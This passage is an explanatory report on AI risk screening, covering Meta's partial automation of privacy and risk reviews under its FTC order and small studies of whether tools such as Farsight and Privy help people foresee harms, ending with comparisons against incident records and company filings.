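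A ready-made list may also discourage people from thinking for themselves. After a series of workshops, Govers and colleagues recommended that AI offer only hints during early brainstorming, and only when people get stuck. In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit*, Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026) went further. They deliberately kept AI out of the reflection and instead used cards that set values against possible harms. The essay chatbot's team could get some of the benefits of both approaches by writing its own list first and then using Farsight to look for gaps.

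## How does a large company automate its reviews?

Tools such as Farsight suggest possible harms and leave the decision to people. A company with thousands of product changes to check each year may want software to make some of those decisions. The best-documented case is Meta. A US government order sets out what Meta must review, reporters have obtained internal documents about its automation, and Meta has published its own account. These sources differ on how much the AI decides.

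### What Meta has to review

In 2019 Facebook (now Meta) agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC had accused the company of deceiving users about their control over their personal data. The settlement runs for 20 years and requires a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice before launch (FTC, 2019).

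The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires each review to assess the risks to users' data, the safeguards against them, and whether users get enough notice and, if necessary, give consent. Meta must record whether it approved the product, approved it with conditions or rejected it. It must also write a report on any product that poses a material risk, such as a completely new product, one directed at minors, or one that uses health, financial or biometric data. The report must list any known safeguards that Meta decided not to use and give a reason for each.

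If Meta built the essay chatbot, it would need the longer report, which would have to cover how long Meta keeps the essays and who else receives them. But the order is about personal data, so it doesn't require anyone to ask whether pupils will stop thinking for themselves. Meta also reviews products for wider risks, such as harm to young people, but the order requires this only where users' data is involved.

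The clause on privacy reviews specifies what a review must cover but does not require a person to carry it out, which appears to leave Meta room to automate. Meta must also hire an outside assessor to check its privacy programme every two years, and the assessor may not rely mainly on what Meta's managers say.

The first assessment covered the six months up to April 2021. According to the FTC's 2023 *Order to Show Cause*, the assessor found the main elements of the programme in place but called for substantial additional work. The FTC blacked out the findings on privacy review in the public version, so outsiders have no baseline from the years when people did most of the reviewing.

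Automation was already part of Meta's plan. *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) listed better use of automation among the improvements the assessor had identified, and *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) described the company's continued investment in automating manual processes.

### From expert review to "instant decision"

Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* reports an average of 1,400 reviews a month in 2024. Privacy experts from several teams evaluated each project and decided what had to change before launch. If they disagreed with the product team, the dispute went to senior leaders and ultimately to the chief executive. Meta had already automated some of the work by reusing past reviews of similar projects. Software also checked whether engineers had built the safeguards they had agreed to.

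In May 2025, the US broadcaster NPR reported on internal documents showing that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of all its risk assessments (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*). A product team would fill in a questionnaire and, in most cases, get an "instant decision" listing risk areas and requirements. The team itself would then confirm that it had met the requirements before launching.

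Previously, Meta's risk assessors had to approve an update before it could go out to billions of users. Under the new process, people would review a project if it involved new risks or its team wanted more feedback, and the team would make that decision. Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, youth risk and "integrity", its term for problems such as violent content and falsehoods. Its European headquarters in Ireland would still make decisions about products and data in the EU.

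If Meta automated 90% of 1,400 monthly reviews, people would handle about 140. This is a rough estimate, because the 1,400 covers only privacy reviews, while NPR's 90% was a maximum for all risk assessments.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions". It neither confirmed nor denied the report's details to Burleigh (2025, *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI*), but said it still relied on human expertise for novel or complex issues.

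Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, gave a fuller reply in *Meta's risk evolution* (2025), an interview with the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff. He said that NPR had mischaracterised the changes and that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He explained that people write down in advance the decisions that don't need a nuanced discussion, and software then applies them. For example, a new product might go through a set of data deletion rules before a final human review. An issue goes to a person if the software flags it or the rules don't cover it.

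Sherman also confirmed parts of NPR's report, saying the process would begin with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. So the first phase seems to have included at least two of the sensitive areas that NPR described as under consideration, youth risk and AI safety.

Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk team in October 2025, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which cites the New York Times. AI would now review low-risk updates, with people auditing the results later, but people would still review high-risk or novel products. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for products, told staff that automation had made compliance "more accurate and reliable". Protti also explained that technology could handle routine processes, according to Shibu's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*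 (2025).

Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, according to its most detailed account, Protti's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (March 2026). AI fills in forms, finds the relevant requirements, scans product proposals for problems and suggests fixes. In most cases it does a first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on novel and high-impact cases. Protti wants manual work to be "the fallback".

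### Three jobs that automation can mean

Some of the disagreement comes from using one word for three jobs. The essay chatbot shows how they differ:

- **Filling in forms.** AI reads the planning document and enters that the users are children and that the product stores their writing. The team can correct any mistakes.
- **Applying fixed rules.** A rule might require every product that stores children's writing to delete it after 90 days. Software adds this requirement whenever the form mentions such writing. Such rules are as consistent as Canada's questionnaire and have the same blind spots as Microsoft's yes/no triggers.
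- **Judging risk.** Someone has to decide whether the chatbot could give a damaging reply to a pupil who describes abuse at home, and whether the planned safeguard is good enough. No simple rule settles that.

| Source | Filling in forms | Applying fixed rules | Judging risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, on 2024 | Not described | Software reuses past reviews and checks that engineers built the safeguards | Privacy experts |
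| Allyn and Bond, May 2025 | Product team answers a questionnaire | Instant decision lists requirements | AI in most cases, people in some |
| Sherman in IAPP, June 2025 | Product team answers a questionnaire | Software applies rules that people wrote | People |
| The Week, October 2025 | Not described | Not described | AI for low-risk updates, with later audits; people for high-risk or novel ones |
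| Protti, March 2026 | AI | AI finds the relevant requirements | AI does a first pass in most cases; experts check |

Sherman and NPR may be describing the same instant decision. If people wrote all the rules, it's fair to say they made the decisions in advance. But someone still has to work out which rules apply and whether the project is low-risk. That step, called triage, depends on how the team describes its product.

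By March 2026, Meta was describing its AI as looking for potential problems in product proposals, a broader role than Sherman had described. That work involves judgement, even if an expert can overrule the AI.

Much then depends on what the experts' "double checking" involves, and Protti doesn't say whether they read every case or only a sample. An expert who spent ten minutes on each of 20,000 reviews would need about 3,300 hours a year, which a company of Meta's size could easily staff. But ten minutes might only be enough to confirm that the AI's summary sounds sensible.

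Another Meta system, a tool for classifying data, divides work between rules and AI. Fixed rules handle about 85% of cases, and a language model handles the 15% that are new or ambiguous, at roughly 400 times the cost (Meta, 2026). In risk review, Meta says the difficult cases go to people instead. Protti gives no similar breakdown for those reviews.

### The objections, and Meta's replies

A former Meta executive told NPR that launching more products faster, with less scrutiny and opposition, creates higher risks. Meta replied that it audits automated decisions on projects that people don't assess. An audit can catch a mistake the system keeps making, but if it happens after launch, users may already have run into the problem.

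Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected to giving product teams more responsibility. He pointed out that most engineers and product managers aren't privacy experts, and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Some past self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Meta's progress update describes privacy as a core part of engineers' performance evaluations. This partly addresses his objection because it gives engineers a reason to care about privacy, but it doesn't give them the knowledge to spot a problem.

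Krieger did accept that Meta could streamline some reviews. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that a company that wants to work both quickly and well needs more AI, because people can do only so much in a given time. She still wanted people to check the automated systems.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, objects to using AI for this work at all. Its article *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) argues that reviewers must understand a product's social context, including whom it affects and how people might use it unexpectedly. The group believes AI only repeats patterns and so can't identify new risks. An AI trained on Meta's past decisions would also learn to approve whatever Meta had approved before.

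A language model can suggest harms that a product team never thought of, so the claim that AI can't identify new risks goes too far. The worry about relying on past decisions has more support, since Meta says it uses earlier reviews of similar projects to automate new ones. If Meta had already approved ten writing tools for adults, the essay chatbot could look like another tool of the same kind. Human review can also fail, as one of the group's main examples is a set of chatbot rules that Meta's staff approved.

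Meta says that people write the rules and handle novel or complex cases. This works only if a person or software recognises that a case is novel. A plan to read children's emotions by webcam would stand out, but a feedback button that slowly makes pupils worse at arguing probably wouldn't, because it looks like an ordinary feature.

### No published error rate

Meta does not appear to have published an error rate for its risk reviews, whether by people or by AI. Protti writes that the AI-based programme delivers "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no figures. Meta could publish how often auditors overturn an automated approval, or how often experts reject the AI's first pass. Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, so even a low rate of missed problems could affect many products.

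Meta has accepted numerical limits on errors elsewhere. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* describes an August 2026 settlement with 51 attorneys general over how Meta checks users' ages. In the first year, Meta's own methods may misclassify no more than 7% of users aged 13 to 15 and 14% of those aged 16 and 17 as adults. The limits fall to 5% and 10% in the second year, and an independent auditor oversees the programme. Risk is harder to check than age because products have no true risk score for an auditor to look up. Even so, Meta could have outside experts review a random sample of automated approvals and publish how often the experts disagreed with them.

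Under the FTC order, Meta must send the assessor a list of the privacy decisions every quarter. The FTC can ask for a copy, but the public can't see the list. In October 2025, after Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise adverts, 36 organisations asked the FTC to say whether it had reviewed Meta's assessment of the plan. In their letter, the Center for Digital Democracy's *Call for FTC Oversight, Investigation, and Suspension* (2025), they also complained that the FTC had paused its 2023 proposal to change the order.

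Those changes would have stopped Meta from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no material gaps. Meta has gone to court to stop the FTC from reopening the order. According to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026), an appeals court revived Meta's challenge, and in April 2026 the US government asked a federal court to reject Meta's latest motion.

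A June 2026 case at Meta shows that a product can fail even when its review sets the right standards. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that the programme's implementation had fallen short of the standards in its privacy review. A month earlier, more than 1,600 employees had signed a petition warning of possible breaches. Meta's automated check on whether engineers have built the agreed safeguards is meant to catch this kind of gap. The failure Bosworth described came after the review, so the case isn't evidence that AI reviews are worse than human ones.

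### How other companies handle reviews

Meta's volume is unusual, but smaller companies face some of the same problems. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's consultations with more than 60 companies through a workshop, other meetings and interviews. The companies took part anonymously, which may have made them more candid. But many were members of the Forum, so they probably paid more attention to AI governance than most firms do.

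A growing number of these companies used a grid of risks and benefits to sort planned uses of AI, but they had no common method for deciding which high-risk uses needed further review. The same product could go to a committee at one company and launch without further review at another. At Microsoft, a product goes to a central office if the answer to any of the Sensitive Uses questions is "yes", whereas Meta left much of that choice to its product teams, according to the documents NPR saw.

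Some companies also used one assessment for several similar products, without a clear test of what counted as similar. Meta's reuse of past reviews raises the same question on a larger scale. For example, the same software might give feedback on adults' cover letters and children's essays, but a child is much less likely to notice bad advice.

Many companies struggled to get information from the outside developers whose models they used. The small company behind the essay chatbot would probably have the same problem, and AI that fills in its forms couldn't supply facts the developer hadn't shared.

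Companies also found it hard to anticipate every risk and tell whether they had reduced one to an acceptable level. Automation doesn't remove that difficulty, because someone still has to decide how many damaging replies to pupils would be too many before software can approve the essay chatbot.

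## Do the tools help people foresee more harms?

Four small studies have tested whether forms and tools like Farsight help people think of harms they would otherwise miss. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) tested ordinary templates on a class of students, and the other three tested software.

| Study | Who took part | What they used | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Heidari | 38 students in teams | One of three assessment templates | Their own answers beforehand |
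| Wang and colleagues | 42 Google staff, working alone | Farsight or a reduced version | A written guide |
| Govers and colleagues | 54 people in ten teams | An AI assistant on a shared whiteboard | Teams without AI |
| Lee and colleagues | 24 people who build AI products, working alone | Privy with AI suggestions | Privy as a plain template |

The software generally led people to write longer or better-rated lists of possible harms. But in all four studies, people assessed short descriptions of products that nobody went on to use, so the results can't show whether the lists contained the harms that would have happened.

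### Longer lists, even without the tool

In the Farsight study, each person first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms of an AI email summariser without help. They then had up to 25 minutes to assess a filter for toxic comments, using one of three aids. Finally, they spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms of an article summariser, again without help. The two summarisers are similar, so a change from the first list to the last suggests people learned something from the aid.

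Three groups of 14 people each used a different aid. One group used the full version of Farsight, and another used Farsight Lite, which has the warning symbol and the sidebar but no tree of harms. The third used a written guide that combined Microsoft's harms modelling framework with a list of 20 types of harm.

| Aid | Average change in harms named without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
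| Written guide | −0.14 |

Practice alone probably doesn't explain the gains, because the group with the guide had the same practice and didn't improve. However, Wang and colleagues tested whether each group's change differed from zero but didn't compare the groups' changes directly. The difference looks large enough to be statistically significant in a direct test, but its size is uncertain because the study had so few participants. Estimated from the published effect sizes, the average gain could plausibly be from 1.3 to 3.6 harms for Farsight and from 1.6 to 4.4 for Farsight Lite.

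Those ranges overlap heavily, so the study gives no reason to think the tree helps people name more harms on their own. The researchers describe the full version as more effective than Lite on all measures, but Lite had the larger gain on this one.

The written guide may also have been easy to outperform. Three people named fewer harms after using it, and the researchers suspect it tired them out. Everyone wrote the last list minutes after using the aid, so it is unclear whether the gain would last until the next project.

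The researchers also had 28 people use a second aid to assess a maths tutor, and compared the lists of harms they made while using it. On average, people listed about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide. This comparison favours the software because the count includes harms that the language model wrote and the person kept. Participants were told to keep only harms they agreed with and would report to colleagues and managers, but choosing from a list is still easier than filling in an empty table.

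Teams with AI also wrote longer lists. Govers and colleagues had teams of strangers assess either a fictional companion chatbot or an AI system that monitors kidney patients and helps allocate transplants. Half the teams could ask an AI assistant for hints, new ideas or related incidents, or have it sort their notes into groups.

| Ideas listed | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
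|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations (ways to reduce risks) | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

The total for the chatbot is 48% higher with AI. The reported increase for the kidney system is 22%, but the counts in the paper's table give 41%. The 22% matches the increase in benefits alone, so it may be an error.

The number of risks, which matters more for a risk screen than the total number of ideas, rose much less, by 20% for the chatbot and 10% for the kidney system. Most of the extra ideas were benefits or mitigations. The kidney teams with AI also seem to have been larger, with 14 people in total compared with 11 in the teams without it. That is 3.3 risks per person with AI and 3.8 without, although larger teams don't necessarily produce proportionally more ideas.

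Fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the AI. That could still be as many as 95 ideas, which would account for most of the 119-idea lead that the teams with AI had.

### Are the extra harms any good?

A tool could lengthen a list by filling it with trivial or far-fetched harms. To check, seven raters scored the 989 harms from the Farsight study for likelihood and severity. Four were among the paper's authors and three were industry researchers. Three raters scored each harm without knowing which aid the person had used. The average scores for the unaided lists did not change significantly in any group, and lists made with Farsight scored about the same as lists made with the guide.

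This would be reassuring if the raters had agreed with each other, but they barely did. The study measured inter-rater agreement with weighted kappa, a version of this formula that gives partial credit for near misses:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The raters' kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. In the simple version of the formula, if two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.14 means they agree 57% of the time.

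The scores are so noisy that Farsight might have led people to name somewhat better or worse harms without the averages showing it. The researchers think that the raters disagreed partly because their backgrounds differed, and that more or better raters wouldn't solve the problem. A teacher, a pupil and an engineer could honestly disagree about how much a harsh comment from the essay chatbot would hurt. If a company has one person rate severity, the result may depend heavily on whom it asks.

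Govers and colleagues recruited 90 people online who worked in law or AI engineering and used AI at least three times a week. Each idea received ratings from five of them. The table shows the average ratings for risks.

| Rating of risks | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (1–5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
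| Probability (1–7) | 4.83 | 4.40 | 4.88 | 4.99 |
| Severity (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Easy to engage with or apply (1–5) | 3.76 | 3.55 | 3.72 | 3.69 |
| Specific to this product (1–3) | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| Novelty (1–3) | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

For the chatbot, risks from the teams with AI scored 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on the first four measures but were no more original. For the kidney system, the only significant difference was that the risks were more specific to the product. The mitigations also scored slightly higher for effectiveness (3.85 against 3.68), but the benefits were less specific than those from teams without AI.

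These raters had an overall Kendall's W of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is higher than the Farsight raters' kappa but can't be compared with it directly. W measures whether raters put ideas in a similar order, while kappa measures whether they give the same scores. If a strict rater gives three risks 1, 2 and 3 and a lenient one gives them 3, 4 and 5, W would be 1, meaning perfect agreement, even though the raters scored every risk differently.

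A bigger problem is that only one team worked under each combination of product, brainstorming method and AI access. Three chatbot teams had AI and three didn't, and for the kidney system it was two and two. One unusually good team could therefore raise the average for all the teams with AI, or for all those without it. The statistical model the researchers describe includes the brainstorming method and AI access but not the team, so it treats dozens of ideas from the same few people as independent evidence.

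With so few teams, luck could easily affect the results. Even if AI made no difference, all three teams in one group would outscore all three in the other about one time in ten. With two teams in each group, that would happen one time in three. The chatbot result is promising and the kidney result is weaker, but neither is firm.

The researchers suggest that AI helps most when people know enough about the subject to build on its suggestions. That would explain the difference between the two products, since most people understand companionship better than transplant allocation. The language model may also have been too weak. The assistant and Privy ran on GPT-4.1, and Farsight ran on Google's older PaLM 2. Both models are much weaker than those available in December 2026, which might give better suggestions on a specialist subject. A team that knows little about transplants would still struggle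 to tell which suggestions were right.

The Privy study gives better evidence on quality, because Lee and colleagues randomly assigned individuals to the two versions. The 24 participants, none of them privacy experts, each assessed either a meeting assistant or a social media feature that determines who sees a post. Everyone picked three risks from 12 types and wrote a plan to reduce them, so list length could not favor either version. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports without being told which version each participant had used.

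| Average expert rating (1–6) | With AI suggestions | Plain template |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| The risk could have a significant impact | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| The plan addresses the risk | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| The plan is specific to the product | 4.96 | 3.46 |
| The plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

On this scale, 3 means "slightly disagree" and 4 means "slightly agree", so the experts were lukewarm about the template group's plans and moderately positive about the AI group's.

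Some of that gain may come from better writing. Participants could copy the AI's suggestions into their reports, and the experts also rated the AI group's descriptions as clearer. The experts weren't shown the name of the tool, but its prose style was still visible in the reports. The study also had no group that worked without Privy, so it can't show whether either version is better than no tool.

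### People notice what the form asks about

Even when an aid doesn't help people list more harms, it can change what they consider first. Before using an aid, most participants in the Farsight study began by asking how the technology might fail, such as by writing a wrong summary. After using any of the three aids, including the written guide, more of them began by asking who would use the product and for what. The full version of Farsight had the strongest effect. It also led more people to consider those who never use the product and harms that follow from other harms. One participant first thought about "protecting the AI company" and later about its users.

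The essay chatbot's engineers might similarly think first of the risk that it makes up quotations. They could find different problems if they started with a particular pupil, such as one who is learning English and has nobody at home to check the feedback.

The classroom study shows that people closely follow a form's wording. Johnson and Heidari had student teams assess a lifelike video chatbot, either as a general-purpose product or as a tool for interviewing job candidates. Each team used Canada's questionnaire, Microsoft's template or a form from the US Chief Information Officers Council, a group of federal technology officials. Students on each team played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a user representative. The exercise and the questionnaires before and after it took place in a single 80-minute class.

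Five students added stereotyping to their top concerns afterwards, and all five had used Microsoft's template. Several who used the US form, the only one with a question about under-18s, added the effect on children. A team that assessed the essay chatbot with either of the other two forms would have to think of its users' age unprompted.

Half the students also changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5, and 15 of the 19 who changed their rating became more concerned. But the study had no control group and no significance tests. Some people give different answers when asked the same question twice, and a group discussion without a form to fill in might have had the same effect.

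Some students also said that the forms left out types of harm, and one pointed out that the Canadian questionnaire had no question about which groups the system might harm most. Others said they had to guess because the product description was only one paragraph long. The forms worked especially poorly for the general-purpose chatbot, because its possible harms depended on which industry used it. These complaints matter for early screening because the researchers wrote the descriptions to match what a team would know at the idea stage.

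### A longer list may catch nothing new

Suppose the essay chatbot will cause five serious harms in schools. Before using a tool, the team lists eight possible harms, including two of those five. After using it, the team lists eleven. The three additions match the average gain with Farsight Lite, but their usefulness depends on how many would actually happen.

| List | Real harms on the list | Recall | Precision |
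|---|---|---|---|
| Original eight | 2 of 5 | 40% | 25% |
| Eleven, none of the additions real | 2 of 5 | 40% | 18% |
| Eleven, one addition real | 3 of 5 | 60% | 27% |
| Eleven, all three additions real | 5 of 5 | 100% | 45% |

The Farsight result is compatible with every explanation in the table for the longer list. To distinguish between them, researchers would need to know every harm the product would cause, which nobody knows for a product that exists only as a description. Comparing predictions with recorded incidents comes closer, but those records are incomplete.

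The way researchers count harms can also make a list look more thorough. In the Farsight study, participants entered who would be harmed in one column and how in another. A made-up quotation in the chatbot's feedback could then become three entries, for the pupil who repeats it, the teacher who marks it wrong and the parent who complains. Farsight trains people to consider each stakeholder in turn, so it may raise the count partly by teaching them to split one problem into several entries. All three entries here come from the same fault, though listing them separately can still be useful because the pupil and the teacher may need different safeguards.

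Plausibility ratings have a different weakness, because they tend to be higher for immediate harms than for later ones. Some teams in the workshop study used the Futures Wheel, a method in which people repeatedly ask what would happen next. For the companion chatbot, the average plausibility of risks fell from 3.69 for direct consequences to 3.55 for the next step and 3.32 for the one after. For the kidney system, it fell from 3.79 to 2.72, although the last step had only six risks.

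Raters might mark down a slow loss of writing skill because it is several steps away from the launch of the essay chatbot. Doubting a long chain of events is reasonable, since every step has to happen, but this could still turn out to be the main harm. A company that kept only the most plausible items on its list could easily drop it.

### Confidence can be insight or false comfort

After their workshops, the chatbot teams with AI reported less anxiety than those without it about being responsible for the product (1.77 against 2.47 on five-point scales, which were used for all these ratings) and more confidence in carrying out a risk assessment (3.80 against 3.03). They were also more comfortable using the chatbot or recommending it to a friend (2.74 against 1.97). For the kidney system, none of these differences was significant, and average confidence was slightly lower with AI.

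The chatbot teams with AI listed more risks but felt more comfortable with the product. Their comfort could reflect insight, since they had also found more ways to reduce the risks, and a problem with a plausible solution is less frightening than a vague worry. One participant reported seeing risks they were "otherwise unaware of".

But the comfort could also be false, since a written safeguard protects nobody until someone builds it. The teams with AI had also listed more than twice as many benefits, which may have made them view the product more favorably. One participant felt reassured that "engineers and developers are trying hard to mitigate potential risks", though the company was fictional. Another admitted that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said".

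The Privy study gives a more direct reason to distrust people's own judgement. Participants rated their plans as effective for 56 of the 72 risks, or 78%. When the experts judged whether the plans addressed the risks, their average rating was 3.86 out of 6, just below "slightly agree".

The two groups in that study found their versions about equally useful and easy to use, although the experts rated the AI group's reports much higher. A company therefore can't judge a screening tool just by asking its staff whether they like it. The evidence for Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues' card toolkit has the same limitation. They surveyed 30 designers and interviewed 12, who found the cards valuable, but that doesn't show whether the cards help designers catch more harms.

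AI help doesn't always reassure people. Some Farsight users felt anxious or overwhelmed because they saw many possible harms but didn't know how to prevent them. In the Privy study, 10 of the 24 participants saw more risks or fewer benefits in the product afterwards. The difference may be because the tested version of Farsight offered no solutions, while the workshop assistant wrote mitigations on request. If so, people's comfort may depend more on whether the tool offers solutions than on how dangerous the product is. None of these studies tested whether the more confident teams also missed fewer problems, so we can't tell whether their confidence reflected insight or false comfort.

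## Which harms are foreseen and which are missed?

Researchers can get some idea of what people miss by comparing the kinds of harm people write about with the kinds that later make the news. Rao and colleagues did this with their catalog of risks from model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They sorted these risks and the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, as of January 2025, into the seven categories of the MIT Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks.

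| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxic content | 44% | About 40% combined with capability failures | 27% |
| Capability failures | 37% | About 40% combined with bias | 24% |
| Misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation, including a model's own false statements | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
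| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Bias and capability failures make up 81% of what developers write about and 51% of incidents, so developers' main concerns are real. Misuse is the most underrepresented risk in developers' writing compared with its share of incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of incidents. In one case, scammers used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The catalog contains a related warning, that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces", but a product team can do almost nothing with it.

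Researchers' frameworks come closer to the incident record on misuse, but they give much more space than it does to social, economic and environmental harm. Rao and colleagues consider this forward-looking, because such harms build up slowly and rarely make the news. That may be right, but the numbers would look the same if researchers were worrying too much about these harms.

### Why a gap is not a miss rate

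The table's columns count different things, which is one reason the misuse row can't show that developers miss about four in five cases of misuse. One sentence on fraud in a model card can cover a thousand scams, while the database may list each scam separately.

The shares in each column also have to add up to 100%, so each category's share depends on how many entries the others have. Suppose the essay chatbot's team lists 20 risks, of which 8 concern bias and 1 concerns misuse, namely that pupils will make the chatbot write their essays. After launch there are 10 incidents, and 4 of them involve this misuse. Misuse is 5% of the list and 40% of the incidents, even though the team foresaw all 4 misuse incidents. If the team deleted its 8 bias risks, misuse would rise to 8% of the list, although the team would have foreseen less.

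Model cards also differ from screens because they describe a model that could end up in hundreds of products, while a screen starts from one product and its users. About 85% of the cards with a risk section had no substantive information in it, usually because nobody had filled in the template. The developers' column also counts copied text every time it appears.

The incidents also come mostly from the news, and a language model did much of the sorting. When Rao and colleagues tested the model on the MIT repository, it matched the human labels 83% of the time, and many of the mismatches involved misuse or misinformation. Sorting errors could therefore explain the difference between 10% and 13% for misinformation. The difference between 4% and 22% for misuse is probably too large for that, but it shows only that developers write little about misuse in their public documents.

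A comparison in computer security relies much less on the news. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, checked an expert ranking of security risks against 6,639 incidents. The ranking comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, and draws on a survey of about 29 practitioners. It agreed only weakly with the incident data, with a kappa of about 0.20 and a range of uncertainty that included zero.

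About 95% of those incidents came from databases of software vulnerabilities, so press coverage can't explain most of the disagreement. But these databases also have gaps, because they include only flaws that someone has found and published. Language models sorted the incidents, and the share of their labels that were correct ranged from 13% in the worst categories to 93% in the best. Lambros and Wilson, who help lead the OWASP project, corrected for these errors, but some of the weak agreement may still reflect poor measurement.

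### Most incidents harm people who never used the product

A list of risks can cover every category and still leave out the people who get hurt. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 499 incidents from two public databases, recording what failed and who was harmed. Two of the researchers coded the incidents by hand and discussed every disagreement.

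| What failed | Incidents | Share of all 499 |
|---|---|---|
| How someone used the system | 301 | 60% |
| Development and testing | 118 | 24% |
| Design, including data collection | 112 | 22% |
| Release, such as poor information for users | 9 | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because several things can fail in one incident. Malicious use was the most common failure, with 198 incidents. In 80 incidents, someone used AI secretly or where it wasn't welcome, as when students hand in a chatbot's work as their own. Made-up facts, probably the best-known fault of chatbots, contributed to 56.

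Most incidents harmed people or organisations that hadn't used the system. The study gives no exact overall share, but in its largest category, 177 of 178 cases harmed someone other than the user. That category consists mainly of impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness.

Made-up facts were the failure that most often hurt users, and a team can test for those on a working model. People who didn't use the product were hurt most often by what a user chose to do. If the essay chatbot's team thought only about the pupils who use it, the stakeholder table on its screening form could easily leave out a classmate whose writing style a pupil copies to send a cruel message.

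By contrast, an earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues (2024) of 639 reports on AI of all kinds found that most incidents harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which makes it easy to produce fakes of other people. That is plausible, but Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the reports, so their method could explain some of the difference.

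The 499 incidents aren't a fair sample of all harm either. Deepfakes attract news coverage, while employees' secret use of AI at work is likely to go unreported. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed, the coders assumed the worst case. They attributed only six incidents to a developer's failure to anticipate a plausible use, but outsiders can rarely tell from a news story what a developer expected.

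### Company filings come closer to a miss rate

To estimate a miss rate, researchers need to match each incident with what the same company had written about its risks. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) did this with filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies registered with the commission must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can face legal liability if they mislead.

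The researchers matched 1,901 incidents with filings by the companies that had provided or used the AI. They counted an incident as missed if the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next regular filing. Half of the incidents were missed, and the share depended on where the harm arose.

| Where the harm arose | Incidents | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the model itself does, such as errors or biased output | 1,107 | 44% |
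| Human interaction: how people use, misuse or rely on the product | 472 | 58% |
| Systemic: effects across many users, institutions or years | 315 | 60% |

Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate the difference between foreseen and missed harms. Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed that type of risk. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and Alphabet's filings didn't mention that type of risk before or after the incident.

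A company may leave a harm out of its filings because it didn't foresee the harm or didn't expect it to cost investors money. The second explanation fits the data well. Companies missed 98% of incidents that damaged public information, democratic processes or the balance of power. Victims of discrimination or a privacy breach can complain or sue, but nobody in particular has a claim when the public loses access to independent news. Allmendinger and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, though they couldn't observe what each incident cost.

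The two explanations call for different remedies. A direct question on the screening form could help if a company ignores a harm because the harm costs it nothing. But if nobody could have foreseen the harm at that stage, the answer would only be a guess.

The share of missed incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, after companies began to describe many more AI risks. Some of this is real progress, but almost half of the valid matches between incidents and disclosed risks relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, which can cover many incidents. Companies also remain selective about which risks they disclose. Tesla disclosed the risk of people relying too much on its driver-assistance features, while Alphabet, Meta and Snap largely omitted the same type of risk for their chatbots.

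### When a harm becomes visible

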